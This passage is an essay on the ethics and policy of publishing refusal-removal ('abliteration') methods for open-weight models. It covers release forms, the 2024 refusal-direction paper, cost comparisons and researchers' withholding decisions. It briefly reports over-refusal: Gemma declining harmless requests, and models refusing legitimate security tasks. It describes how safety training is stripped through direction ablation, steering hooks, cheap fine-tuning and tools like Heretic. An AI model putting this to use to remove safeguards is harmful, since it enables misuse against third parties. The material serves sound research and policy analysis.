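# Releasing methods that remove safety training from open-weight models without releasing modified weights

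## What can be released: weights, adapters, vectors, tools and papers

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Developers train most of these models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with weapons or fraud, but anyone with a copy can undo that training. Refusal removal is any change that stops a model from declining such requests, and one family of these changes is called "abliteration". Someone who has made the change can publish the altered model, or keep it private and publish only what others need to repeat the change, which may be a small file, a program, a list of settings or a scientific paper. People disagree about whether the second kind of release differs from the first in its effects, in the responsibility it carries and in law.

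### Weights and their publication

A language model is a neural network, a large collection of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. Each strength is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as adjusting the weights when the model makes mistakes. After training, the weights determine how the model turns an input into an output, as the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, explained in its 2024 report on open models.

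A checkpoint is a complete saved set of weights. The checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, holds about 117 billion weights in a file of about 61 gibibytes. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Anyone who downloads the file gets the result of that training without paying for it. The model runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b runs on systems with as little as 16 gigabytes.

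A developer can also keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests through a website or an API. Bengio and colleagues arrange the options on a seven-step scale, from models that no user can access to models published with weights, data, code and no restrictions on use. Most models called "open source" fall short of the last step because their developers publish the weights but withhold the training data and training code. Meta's Llama models also come with a restrictive licence.

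*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open models. More people can access them, and users can customise them more freely and run them on their own machines. The developer can neither withdraw access nor monitor use. The same freedom to customise lets a speaker of a neglected language adapt a model to that language and lets someone else remove the model's refusals.

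Publishing a model's weights also removes the protections that a company builds around the model, such as filters on what users type and what the model answers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer can ship such filters with open weights, but that anyone who has the model can trivially disable them. The remaining safeguards are in the weights themselves, and the most familiar is refusal training.

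Nobody can recall model weights once they are published. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. OpenAI had no comparable way to reverse that release. Weights shared with a limited group can also become public. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) recounts that Meta at first gave researchers access to its LLaMA weights case by case, and within a week somebody had leaked them to the public internet. NTIA cites the example of Mixtral 8x7b, which the French company Mistral AI released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

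Taking files down still has some effect. GitHub, a code-hosting site, told NTIA that anything posted online is obscure by default, and that wide availability depends on the platforms where people find things. Bengio and colleagues likewise judge that removal from Hugging Face or GitHub significantly hinders casual malicious users, although motivated ones can still find a copy stored or hosted elsewhere. People who want to run a very large model are also more likely to need a commercial data centre, which can be put under legal pressure.

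### How a model learns to refuse

Training has two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns language and general knowledge from a very large amount of text. Developers usually teach it to refuse during the second stage, post-training, which shapes how it behaves.

The simplest method is to train the model to imitate examples. The developer collects requests with good answers and includes some harmful requests paired with polite refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments, reports that refusals need to make up only roughly 5 per cent of the examples, which is often enough to make a model respond safely to about 95 per cent of harmful prompts.

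Larger developers add a second step, reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards better answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI does this after training a model to imitate worked examples of reasoning about a written safety policy. The reward used to depend on whether the model had refused correctly. For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to "safe-completion" training, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, then multiplies the two scores. An answer with helpfulness 0.9 and safety 0 gets a reward of 0, while a polite refusal that points to a safe alternative might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. A model trained this way may give a general, harmless answer where an older one would have refused, so counting refusals captures less of its safety training.

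Post-training mostly changes a model's behaviour and leaves its knowledge in place. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. A model that declines a question may well be able to answer it. Removing refusals exposes that ability without itself teaching the model anything new, so some developers also filter dangerous material out of the training data.

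Refusals have been cheap to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews the experiments, including one in which researchers reversed the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large Meta model, for less than 200 dollars of computing. Other researchers found that further training on innocuous data can weaken refusals by accident. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in 13 chat models depends on a simple internal feature, which may partly explain these results.

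Better training has not yet solved this problem. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of teaching refusal on three models of eight to nine billion parameters. The goal was refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, does not reduce the model's general ability, and can be corrected by a developer with small, targeted edits. None of the methods achieved all three. The last property is also a drawback for open-weight models, because if a developer can correct a model with a small edit, a stranger can probably change it that way too.

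### Six forms of release

Someone who has worked out how to remove a model's refusals can share the result in at least six forms. The table lists them roughly in order of how much work they leave to the recipient, from least to most.

| Form | What the recipient must already have | Skill needed | Does it do anything alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified checkpoint | A computer that can run the model, and ordinary software for running models | Little: load the model and use it | Yes |
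| Adapter | The same, plus the matching original model | Little more: attach one file to another | No |
| Steering vector with its hook | The matching original, and software that gives access to its internal signals | Some programming, unless the hook comes ready to run | No |
| Recipe | The original, the named software, and enough computing power to make the change | Ability to follow a technical record and repair what goes wrong | No |
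| Removal tool | The original, and a computer that can hold it while the program works | From very little to a good deal, depending on how much the tool automates | It runs, but has no result without a model |
| Paper | The original, computing power, and usually code the reader has to write | Research-level reading and programming | No |

The order of tools and recipes in this ranking is approximate. A well-automated removal tool may require less work from its user than a recipe does, even though only the recipe describes a specific finished result.

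A **modified checkpoint** is a complete set of weights, saved after the change and usable on its own. Recipients can use it without knowing how it was made or that an unmodified version ever existed. Such checkpoints are common. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have trained further specifically to disable safeguards. Anyone who publishes a modified checkpoint is also redistributing somebody else's model in altered form.

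An **adapter** is a small file of weight changes that works only together with the original model. The usual kind comes from *LoRA* (2021), a paper on specialising large models with fewer computing resources. Its method freezes the original weights, which form large grids of numbers, and expresses the change to each grid as the product of two thin ones. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 holds a million numbers, while two thin grids of 1,000 by 10 and 10 by 1,000 hold 20,000 in total. Multiplying the thin grids gives a correction for every weight in the original grid. Because those corrections fit one particular model, the file is generally of no use with a different one.

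Adapters are a common way to share changes to a model. By 2023 people had already made hundreds of thousands of them for text and image models, according to *S-LoRA* (2023), a paper on running many adapters at once. They serve all kinds of purposes, so a rule against all adapters would cover many that have nothing to do with safety. The format also doesn't indicate which adapters remove refusals.

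**Steering vector with its hook.** As a model runs, it passes long lists of numbers, called activations, from layer to layer. A steering vector is another such list, which shifts the model's behaviour when code called a hook applies it to the activations. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) describes the technique as guiding a frozen model while it runs, without updating the weights. The vector represents a contrast in meaning; *From Weights to Activations* (2026) gives love against hate and truthful against deceptive as examples. A multiplier sets the strength of the effect, as in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), an early paper on the method.

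The hook, also called injection code, is the code that reads or alters the signals. A publisher can release the vector and the hook together or separately. On its own, the vector is a list of numbers that does nothing, and the hook is general-purpose software that interpretability researchers use every day. Neither the publisher nor the user ever needs to create a modified checkpoint. The stored model stays as its developer published it, and it behaves as before once the hook is turned off.

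A **recipe** records software versions and settings that let another person rebuild a modified checkpoint. Researchers routinely write recipes so that others can check their work. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of AI agents that use tools, includes one for making models refuse more often. Its appendix lists the training data, settings and random seed, and notes that the researchers merged the resulting adapter into the original model before testing it. A recipe for removing refusals would look much the same. How exactly a recipe reproduces a given checkpoint depends on how complete it is and whether the software and data it names are still available.

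A **removal tool** is a program that removes safety training from the user's own copy of a model. Its author never handles that copy and may not know which models people use it on. Checkpoints, adapters and vectors are each specific to one model, but a tool may work on many, possibly including some created after it was written, if they share a similar design.

A paper describes a method in words and equations and reports the results of trying it. Readers need time and expertise to turn that description into working code. However, researchers in the field normally publish code and models with their papers, as Nguyen and colleagues did with their comparison of refusal training, and a paper with runnable code is close to being a tool. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* made the related point in 2023 that outsiders can sometimes rebuild a partly released model and then share all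 of it.

### A patch plus the original

Arithmetic shows how a file that does nothing alone can have the same effect as a modified model. Take a "model" with four weights, arranged in a grid W, and an input x made of two numbers:

W = [[2, 1], [0, 3]]  x = (1, 2)

To get the output, multiply each row of W by the input and add up. The first row gives 2×1 + 1×2 = 4 and the second gives 0×1 + 3×2 = 6, so the original model answers (4, 6). Now suppose someone wants to change the weight in the top right corner from 1 to 0. They can write that change down as a patch, a grid of the same shape that holds only the difference:

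D = [[0, −1], [0, 0]]

One way to use the patch, which corresponds to a modified checkpoint, is to add it to the weights and save the result. The new grid W + D is [[2, 0], [0, 3]], and for the same input it gives (2, 6). The other way, which corresponds to an adapter, is to leave W unchanged on the disk, run the input through both grids and add the outputs. The original gives (4, 6) and the patch gives (−2, 0), which again add up to (2, 6). The two methods agree for every input because (W + D)x always equals Wx + Dx.

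The rule also holds for real adapters. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) states it for adapted language models, and the original LoRA paper notes that a user can compute the sum once, store it and run the result like any other model. According to *Scaling Sparse Fine-Tuning to Large Language Models* (2024), this is possible because the adapter works in parallel with the original grid, with no nonlinear step in between.

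A fixed steering vector can also have a stored equivalent. Many layers of a network add a constant list of numbers, called a bias, to their output, and *Why Steering Works* (2026) shows that adding the same vector on every run amounts to changing that bias. Arditi and colleagues also describe the run-time and stored-weight versions of their own change to refusal as equivalent. Not every run-time change has a stored equivalent. For instance, a hook can act on only some requests in a way that no single fixed edit of the weights reproduces.

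Conversion also works in reverse, because anyone who has both W and W + D can subtract W to recover D. A publisher who starts with a modified checkpoint can therefore release only the patch. In the toy case, D contains none of W's numbers, and someone who receives only D cannot tell that W held a 2, a 1 and a 3. D by itself turns the input into (−2, 0), which is useless. But anyone who already has W can add D to produce the modified model, and very many people already have the weights of a popular open-weight model.

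### Three questions

The arithmetic determines what a patch can do when someone uses it. How many people will use it, who is responsible for the results, and which rules apply are separate questions.

The usual measure of a release's effect on misuse is marginal risk, the harm it adds to what people could already do without it. Kapoor and colleagues built a framework around this idea to compare open models with closed ones and with older technology such as web search. They concluded that there was too little research at the time to establish the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse. For methods that remove refusals, marginal risk depends heavily on what is already available. The first working method for a new model may add a good deal of risk, while another patch for a model with dozens of modified checkpoints online may add almost none.

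The main reason to expect these forms of release to differ in effect is that they require different levels of skill. Bengio and colleagues observe that many users lack the ability or the incentive to remove safeguards. A modified checkpoint spares those users the work, while a recipe or a paper still leaves them to do it. However, only one capable reader needs to follow the recipe and upload the result for everyone else to have access to a modified checkpoint.

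Marginal risk is an imperfect guide to release decisions. NTIA, which adopted it, warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. Bengio and colleagues add that a series of releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can raise the total risk substantially. Both objections apply to the argument that "it was already possible", particularly when the same community recently made it possible.

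**Is the releaser equally responsible?** Several parties can contribute to a harmful use: the developer who released the original weights, whoever devised the removal method, the person who applied it, possibly a site that hosted the files, and the person who typed the harmful request. The same person often devises and applies the method when the release is a modified checkpoint, but usually not when it is a tool or a paper, so the releaser of a tool or paper can say that somebody else made the decisive choice. The strength of that excuse presumably depends on what the releaser knew and intended, and on how much work was left for the other person. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be held accountable when people modify open-weight models for harmful purposes, and Casper and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to long chains of modification and redistribution, often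 across several countries.

Developers' licences commonly cover the original model and its derivatives, meaning whatever a licence or law treats as made from the original and so bound by its terms. A modified checkpoint is an obvious candidate. An adapter is a less obvious one because it may contain none of the original's weights, and a general-purpose tool or a paper is even harder to classify as a derivative. Hosting platforms, which store and serve models or code, face a similar problem. A platform can prohibit models modified for harmful purposes, but that rule may not cover a program that performs the modification, because the program is not itself a model. A different company with different terms may also host the program.

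How much harm a release could do doesn't settle whether it breaches a licence. An adapter might do as much harm as the checkpoint it replaces and still fall outside a licence that covers only models. A modified checkpoint might clearly breach its licence without adding anything to what people could already do.

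## The 2024 paper that published a refusal-removal method

In spring 2024, Arditi and colleagues published a method that stops open-weight chat models from refusing requests and requires no further training. Their forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, was online by 28 April, and the full paper followed in June. They released the method and its code, but neither the post nor the paper offers a modified checkpoint. They argued that the release added little risk because people could already remove refusals in other ways.

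### What the researchers found

The project began as interpretability research, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. The group first tried to trace the individual components responsible for refusal. They found the rough outline of a mechanism but learned little from it, so they looked for a broader pattern in the activations instead.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports that each model tested had one pattern of internal activity, called a direction, that was strong for harmful requests and weak for harmless ones. Suppressing it stopped most refusals, and strengthening it made models refuse harmless requests too. Google's Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

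The result held for 13 models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. In Llama 3 8B, the method cut the share of answers to harmful requests that contained a refusal phrase from 95 to 1 per cent, and the share that an automated judge rated safe from 97 to 15 per cent. Scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed for most models, but every model lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

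The method worked less well on some models than on others. With Meta's default instructions placed before each conversation, the modified Llama 2 70B complied with only 4.4 per cent of harmful requests on a standard test. Without them it complied with 62.9 per cent, and anyone running their own copy can leave them out. A modified model may also answer a request without being useful. When the researchers asked a modified Gemma 7B for a bomb tutorial, it gave roughly the recipe for a bath bomb, based on baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt.

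Later research has complicated the idea of a single refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found that each had a distinct direction, and that removing one component of refusal left others in place. *Minionese* (2026) summarises 2025 experiments suggesting that a model can still represent a request as harmful after it has stopped refusing it. These findings affect the explanation of the method more than its practical result. Arditi and colleagues had already said that they didn't know what their directions represented.

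### What they released and what they kept

The April post gave the equations for the method and linked to a notebook, a document containing runnable code, that demonstrated it. The paper added a link to the full code and an appendix detailing the direction chosen for each of the 13 models. Anyone with the original weights, a computer with enough memory to hold the model and some programming skill could use this material to recompute a direction. The search took about an hour for the largest models, so ready-made files of directions would have saved a capable user little time.

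Arditi's group tested modified weights and shared some privately with at least one other researcher, Volkov, who used them in *Badllama 3* (2024) to compare several removal methods. The group gave the public only the means to make such weights. In its ethics statements, the group defends publishing the method but doesn't mention the weights.

### The argument for publishing

The group defended publication twice, and the two versions differ slightly. Together they amount to this argument:

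1. People can already remove an open-weight model's refusals by training it further on harmful examples, and this is widely known.
2. The new method is simpler and cheaper, but it is not the first to do this.
3. The developers of all the tested models had also published base models, which have had no safety training.
4. The risk of misuse from current models may be relatively low.
5. Publishing the method therefore adds little risk.

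The third premise appears only in the post and the fourth only in the paper. The conclusion also changed. In the April post, the researchers wrote that they did not see disclosure as introducing new risk. In the June paper, they acknowledged that their method "marginally lowers the bar" and claimed only that it did not substantially change the risks of releasing open models.

There is good evidence for the first premise. In autumn 2023, *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) reported undoing the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than 200 dollars. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reported the same for the largest model in that family. The modified model refused 5 of 783 harmful requests, while the original refused 744. In January 2024, a policy brief from Stanford HAI (2024), a university institute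 for AI research, warned policymakers that further training on just ten harmful examples made two major models answer most harmful prompts.

The premise about base models is weaker than it looks, because a base model only continues text. Arditi and colleagues note that it may well respond to a question with another question. Someone who wants a helpful assistant without refusals would still have to train the base model to follow instructions, which takes more work than modifying a finished chat model.

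The argument also rests on the unstated assumption that people who would use the cheaper method would otherwise have used the more expensive one. If many of them would have given up, the new method increases the number of people who remove safety training, even though it adds no new capability.

### How much cheaper was it?

Arditi and colleagues say their method can modify a model with 70 billion parameters for less than $5 of computing. According to their appendix, the search for a direction took about an hour on four graphics processors, or four processor-hours, so the claim holds if each processor costs less than $1.25 an hour to rent. Kapoor and colleagues cite a February 2024 price of $1.80 an hour for a more powerful processor, which would bring the total to $7.20. Their $5 figure is plausible for the older processors Arditi and colleagues used, and any error is only a few dollars.

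The 2023 figure of 200 dollars included the cost of generating training examples, and further training was already becoming cheaper, so the saving was smaller than that figure makes it look.

| Study | Model | Reported cost | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Under $200, including the examples | Harmful requests with answers |
| Arditi and colleagues, June 2024 | Models of 70 billion parameters | Under $5 of computing | Harmful and harmless requests, no answers |
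| Volkov, July 2024 | Llama 3 70B | Under $2.50 of computing | Harmful requests with answers, from earlier work |

Volkov's paper, dated 1 July, came out within two weeks of the paper by Arditi's group, and his figure for further training was half of theirs. When Arditi's group tried further training on Llama 3 8B, it took about ten minutes on one processor and removed slightly more refusals than their own method.

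The new method mainly saved labour. Removing refusals by further training requires a collection of harmful requests paired with harmful answers, and Arditi and colleagues say a good one takes real effort to make. Their method needs only the requests and involves no training. The case against publication therefore depends on how much this reduction in effort and skill matters.

### Marginal risk, step by step

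Kapoor and colleagues designed their framework for model releases, and it has six steps: identify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily people could defend against it, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. When they applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found that six had left steps incomplete. Applying it to a removal method requires comparing the world as it is with one that has the same open-weight models and all the older removal methods, but not the new one.

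Identifying a threat means naming a type of misuse, the people who might attempt it and their resources. In their ethics statement, Arditi and colleagues discuss misuse in general without identifying a threat in this way. An example might be a fraudster who wants to write convincing phishing emails, owns a good home computer and can run downloaded software but cannot train a model.

The existing risk in this case is high. The fraudster can write the emails by hand or use one of the many models that never had safety training. Volkov noted in 2024 that most open-weight models had none. Prompting could also help, since Lermen and colleagues found that a simple prompting trick reduced the refusal rate of the unmodified Llama 2-Chat models to between 35 and 55 per cent.

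Existing defences such as spam filters and fraud laws work the same way whether a person or a model wrote an email. The new method weakens only one defence, the model's refusals, which anyone able to train a model could already bypass.

The fourth step requires evidence that the release adds to this risk. In one example, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk when attackers used them to find software vulnerabilities, partly because automated tools for this already existed. In another, they found that open models added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people. People had been making such images in Photoshop for years, but a specially adapted model makes the task much easier for people without expertise, which was one reason for the finding. Their framework therefore counts greater ease as added risk even when the harm was already possible.

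The fraudster probably gained little directly from the published notebook, because using it still required some programming. He would gain more if somebody else used the method and uploaded a modified checkpoint. Arditi and colleagues had no data on how many people would do so.

Protecting victims is easier than protecting the model. Email providers can improve their filters, but model developers cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. Lermen and colleagues knew of no technique that would provably remove a model's dangerous abilities without damaging it. Developers can still try to make their next model more resistant to the removal of its safety training.

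Arditi and colleagues based their judgement partly on the limited abilities of 2024 models, and they warned that the risk could become significant as models improved. People can keep using a method after the models it was tested on have been replaced. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues similarly that a comparison made when a model is released does not settle how much harm can follow. It recommends setting out in advance what would trigger a new evaluation.

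The added risk for phishing in 2024 was therefore probably small. Spam filters and older models don't provide the same reassurance about a dangerous ability that only the best open-weight models have, and the added risk in that case depends much more on how many people can remove the refusals. Kapoor and colleagues caution that their framework alone can't determine whether to release something, because it provides no way to weigh benefits against risks.

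### Does "already possible" settle the matter?

How much a published refusal-removal notebook widens access depends on whether anyone shares a modified model. Suppose 1,000 people want a version of a new model that never refuses. Ten of them can train a model, and 100 can follow a published notebook. If nobody shares the result, publishing the notebook raises the number of people with an unrestricted model from 10 to 100. But if one of the ten skilled people uploads a modified checkpoint, all 1,000 can have it whether or not the notebook exists.

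The argument that removal was already possible is therefore strongest where skilled people would have shared a modified checkpoint anyway. It is weaker for models that few of them care about and in the period before the first upload. An easier method increases the number of people who might bother, so modified versions of more models tend to appear, and sooner. If removal was already possible, a release doesn't create the ability from nothing, but it may still increase the number of people who use it by an unknown amount.

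A second defence is that publication has benefits. Arditi and colleagues hoped that their work would inform decisions about releasing more powerful models and encourage better safety training. These two benefits require different amounts of disclosure. For someone deciding whether to release a model, a reported cost and success rate are enough to show that its refusals are cheap to remove. A researcher trying to build refusals that are harder to remove needs to understand the method in some detail to see why the current ones fail.

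The technical benefit is easier to document than the effect on policy. *Minionese* describes the 2024 finding as the basis for later methods of both attack and defence. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and act later. Stanford HAI had also given policymakers much the same warning before the forum post appeared.

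### The dispute in the comments

Readers of the forum post argued about whether a cheaper way to remove refusals was a useful result. One commenter doubted that the method worked better than further training in practice, and argued that if it didn't, its success was poor evidence that the group had understood anything about how a model works internally.

Neel Nanda, the project's main supervisor, replied that the work was primarily a test of interpretability on a real task. He agreed that a cheaper way to remove safeguards was not useful in itself, and he wanted more careful measurements before claiming confidently that this method was cheaper. Lawrence Chan, another researcher, agreed that the test was valuable. He argued that interpretability researchers can easily fool themselves, and that success at a difficult task many people care about is some protection against that. He was not claiming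 that refusals were especially important to AI safety.

This scientific defence of the work does not depend on anyone wanting a model without refusals. It supports publishing enough detail for others to check the claim.

Andy Zou, who had published earlier research on steering models, objected that a demonstration accompanying his 2023 paper had already bypassed refusals. Arditi's group replied that the demonstration covered one prompt on one model, and that they could not get reliable results with that approach. On 28 April they added a section on related work. The dispute was about scientific credit, but it also bears on risk. If Zou was right, the new method added even less to what was already public, whereas the group's claim to originality depended on the method being more reliable than anything before it.

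### What the BadLlama researchers held back

The researchers who removed refusals through further training in 2023 made a different choice about what to publish. They wanted to influence decisions about releasing weights, and *unRLHF* (Gade, Ladish and Lermen, 2023) presented its demonstration as part of a case against open-sourcing model weights.

In their study of Llama 2-Chat 70B, Lermen and colleagues, three of the four BadLlama authors, distinguished between the risk that somebody would misuse their model directly and the risk that somebody would repeat the work and misuse the result. They kept the modified weights private and took security precautions against theft because of the first risk, and withheld their training data and exact methods because of the second. They published the general technique, the cost, the refusal rates and some sample answers, and offered to share their test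 questions on request.

They could also have used the "already possible" argument, since they cited two other groups with similar results, one of which had used very few examples. They still decided not to risk making replication easier, and they lost little by withholding the details because they could warn developers by reporting only the outcome. Arditi and colleagues, however, were making a claim about how models work, which other researchers could not easily test without the method.

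Withholding the recipe probably didn't delay anyone for long. The technique was already popular for other purposes, and in July 2024 Volkov reported that standard industry methods removed the safety training of Llama 3 8B in five minutes. His work continued the BadLlama series and used data he described as proprietary. The 2023 decision may mainly have meant that people who wanted to copy the work still had to assemble their own examples, which the 2024 method made unnecessary.

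### What followed publication

People outside the group began using the method before the paper appeared. Volkov reports that somebody published a high-quality version of Llama 3 70B without its refusals 20 days after the model's release. Meta had released the model on 18 April 2024, which dates the modified version to about 8 May, less than two weeks after the forum post and roughly six weeks before the paper. The uploader labelled it "abliterated", which soon became the name for variants of the group's method.

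In a later comment on the post, Nanda pointed to a list of more than 2,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face. He had originally thought publication was clearly fine, because anyone who cared enough could already train the refusals away, and one such person could supply everyone else. He now wrote that he had been wrong about the demand. He guessed that people chose the method because it was easier and cheaper than further training, and because others had written good libraries and tutorials for it. Tools such as Heretic later automated the process.

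That history is fairly strong evidence against the unstated premise that the new method would only replace the old one. It is much weaker evidence about harm, because a count of uploaded models doesn't measure how many people use them or for what, and many may be near-duplicates. The count also doesn't measure how many modified models people would have made by further training, the cost of which had fallen to a few dollars by that summer. Nanda still believed that open models without refusals would have been available either way and that publication had not made them much more available. He had also hoped that the paper would make people more aware of how fragile these safeguards are. He thought it probably had, but he did not know whether that had changed anything.

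## Researchers who shared directions and withheld weights

Arditi and colleagues published their method in 2024 without explaining why they kept the modified weights private. Several later researchers explained similar decisions in their papers' ethics and data availability statements. Some cited licences and others cited the risk of misuse. A capable reader could often replace the withheld files easily.

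### Licence terms as the dividing line

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) tests four removal tools on 16 chat models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters, to help researchers choose a tool. Heretic, which searches automatically for good settings, worked on all 16 models. The other three worked on 11, 9 and 5, partly because Young did not try every combination.

The results varied widely between models. Eight models modified with Heretic still refused between 2 and 54 of 100 harmful requests, based on a count of answers containing typical refusal phrases. This count is probably too high, because some answers contained a warning and then did what the user had asked. Removing safety training also damaged some models. Heretic cut one model's score on school-level maths problems from 71 to 52 per cent, whereas another tool left the same model at 72 per cent.

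Young published the directions he computed, along with his configurations and test results, for anyone to download. He also published some modified checkpoints whose original models have permissive licences. He shares the checkpoints he made from models with restrictive licences only on request, with "verified researchers" who want to reproduce his results.

Young's study withheld modified weights based on licence terms rather than risk. His ethics section lists what the study deliberately left out, and the only weights on the list are those of models "lacking explicit permissive licensing". The list also excludes experiments on closed models such as Claude and GPT, because these would break the providers' terms of service. A decision based on risk would have considered what each model can do, or how completely the tools removed its refusals.

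Licences can be a poor guide to either. The models modified in *Ablating Safety* (Isaac and Gervais, 2026) include three sizes of Qwen2.5, a Chinese open-weight family. The paper lists the versions with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters under the permissive Apache licence and the version with 3 billion under a research licence. Young's rule would therefore allow modified copies of the two smaller models to go online, but not of the largest. Yet when Isaac and Gervais attached adapters to these models, the largest gave no unsafe answers to ten requests for unauthorised activity, while both smaller models became less safe with some of the adapters. Ten requests are too few to rank the models, but the licences plainly didn't reflect this difference.

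Young's request procedure looks a little like a safety measure. A licence that forbids sharing a modified model would not obviously exempt verified researchers, so requiring verification suggests some concern about who receives the files. But he attaches no such condition to the directions, so anyone he turned down could presumably download the direction for the same model and apply it to the original.

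Like Arditi and colleagues, he defends publication mainly by arguing that people could already remove safety training, since all four tools and many modified models were public. Less determined attackers might still benefit from learning which tool damages the model least, or that one tool takes about two minutes while Heretic takes about 45.

Young also appeals to Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. He writes that refusals are a "speed bump" and not a security mechanism if anyone with the weights and a tutorial can remove them. The analogy supports his claim that refusals are weak protection. It does less to justify publishing the means of removal, because an open-weight model has no key to keep secret and even weak protection slows some people down.

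### Withholding what is ready to use

Isaac and Gervais, both at University College London, chose to withhold finished products. They were interested in computer security, where defenders ask models to analyse vulnerabilities and repair code. Models sometimes refuse because these requests resemble preparations for an attack, so a low score on a security test may mean that the model refused rather than that it lacked the skill.

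To separate the two, the researchers tried several changes to small open-weight models. They gave each version 30 authorised security tasks, 20 general tasks and 10 requests for unauthorised activity, which they call out-of-scope. The table shows the main results for the three Qwen2.5 models combined, with the reported rates of unsafe answers converted into counts.

| Version of the models | Security score (0 to 1) | Unsafe answers to 30 out-of-scope requests |
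|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.46 | 3 |
| Hook suppressing one refusal direction | 0.50 | 14 |
| Hook suppressing several refusal directions | 0.51 | 3 |
| Adapter trained on security tasks | 0.87 | 4 |
| Adapter trained to suppress refusals | 0.87 | 4 |
| Adapter trained to suppress refusals and keep general skills | 0.84 | 8 |

Suppressing a single direction barely improved the models' scores on the legitimate security tasks and made them much more willing to answer requests outside those tasks. The unmodified models had refused only 17 per cent of the security tasks, so refusal could explain only part of their low scores. Training on the tasks helped far more. These measurements are rough because a program scored the security answers by looking for required concepts. It counted an out-of-scope answer as unsafe if the answer contained no refusal and was worded like instructions.

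Of the two adapters in the middle of the table, one was meant to teach security work and the other to suppress refusals. With either one, the models refused no security tasks, and the average scores were the same. This matters for anyone trying to write a rule, because a hosting platform could not have told the two apart by these results.

Isaac and Gervais say they limited their release because the research is dual-use, meaning it could be used for good or harm. They withhold modified checkpoints, trained adapters, working attack material and the models' raw non-refusal answers to out-of-scope requests. Their public package contains the source code, cleaned-up prompts, scoring rules, overall results and redacted outputs. Users have to obtain the original models themselves, under each developer's terms.

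Redacting the answers keeps harmful text out of circulation, and nobody can recover that text without running a modified model. Withholding the adapters protects much less, because the package includes the code and examples used to train them, along with the contrasting prompts needed to compute a refusal direction. A reader with the original models and a suitable computer can train equivalent adapters, and the paper presents such reproduction as one of the package's purposes.

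The release is still more cautious than it might seem. The training examples concern defensive work such as fixing a vulnerable function, so the package doesn't include a collection of harmful answers. The models are also small, with at most 3 billion parameters. Publishing the adapters would probably have added little risk, and other researchers need only some computing time to reproduce them.

For high-risk audits, Isaac and Gervais prefer changes made while a model runs, because a laboratory can then test the model without distributing altered weights. This makes sense while the laboratory controls the hook and can switch it off. Once the direction and the hook are public, the fact that the change can be reversed offers no protection, because anyone who downloads them can leave the hook on.

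### Political censorship and the question of purpose

In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) of the University of Virginia used steering vectors to study both safety refusals and political censorship. They published their code in April 2025. Their method steers a model while it runs, so it produces no modified checkpoint to release or withhold.

The researchers began with ordinary safety refusals in eight open-weight models. Their vector can make a model more compliant or, when applied in the opposite direction, make it refuse more. On one standard set of harmful requests, the vector reduced the average probability of refusal from between 66 and 97 per cent, depending on the model, to between 2 and 16 per cent. Applied in the opposite direction, it made Google's Gemma 7B refuse nearly every harmless request in a test where the model had previously refused about 2 per cent.

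Cyberey and Evans then examined three smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Reasoning models normally write out their thinking before they answer, but the researchers found that these models often skipped that step when a prompt touched on a subject sensitive to the Chinese government. The version with 7 billion parameters skipped it for 75 per cent of 1,455 politically sensitive prompts, compared with 5 per cent of harmful prompts and 2 per cent of harmless ones. It also refused 32 per cent of the sensitive prompts, compared with 23 per cent of the harmful ones.

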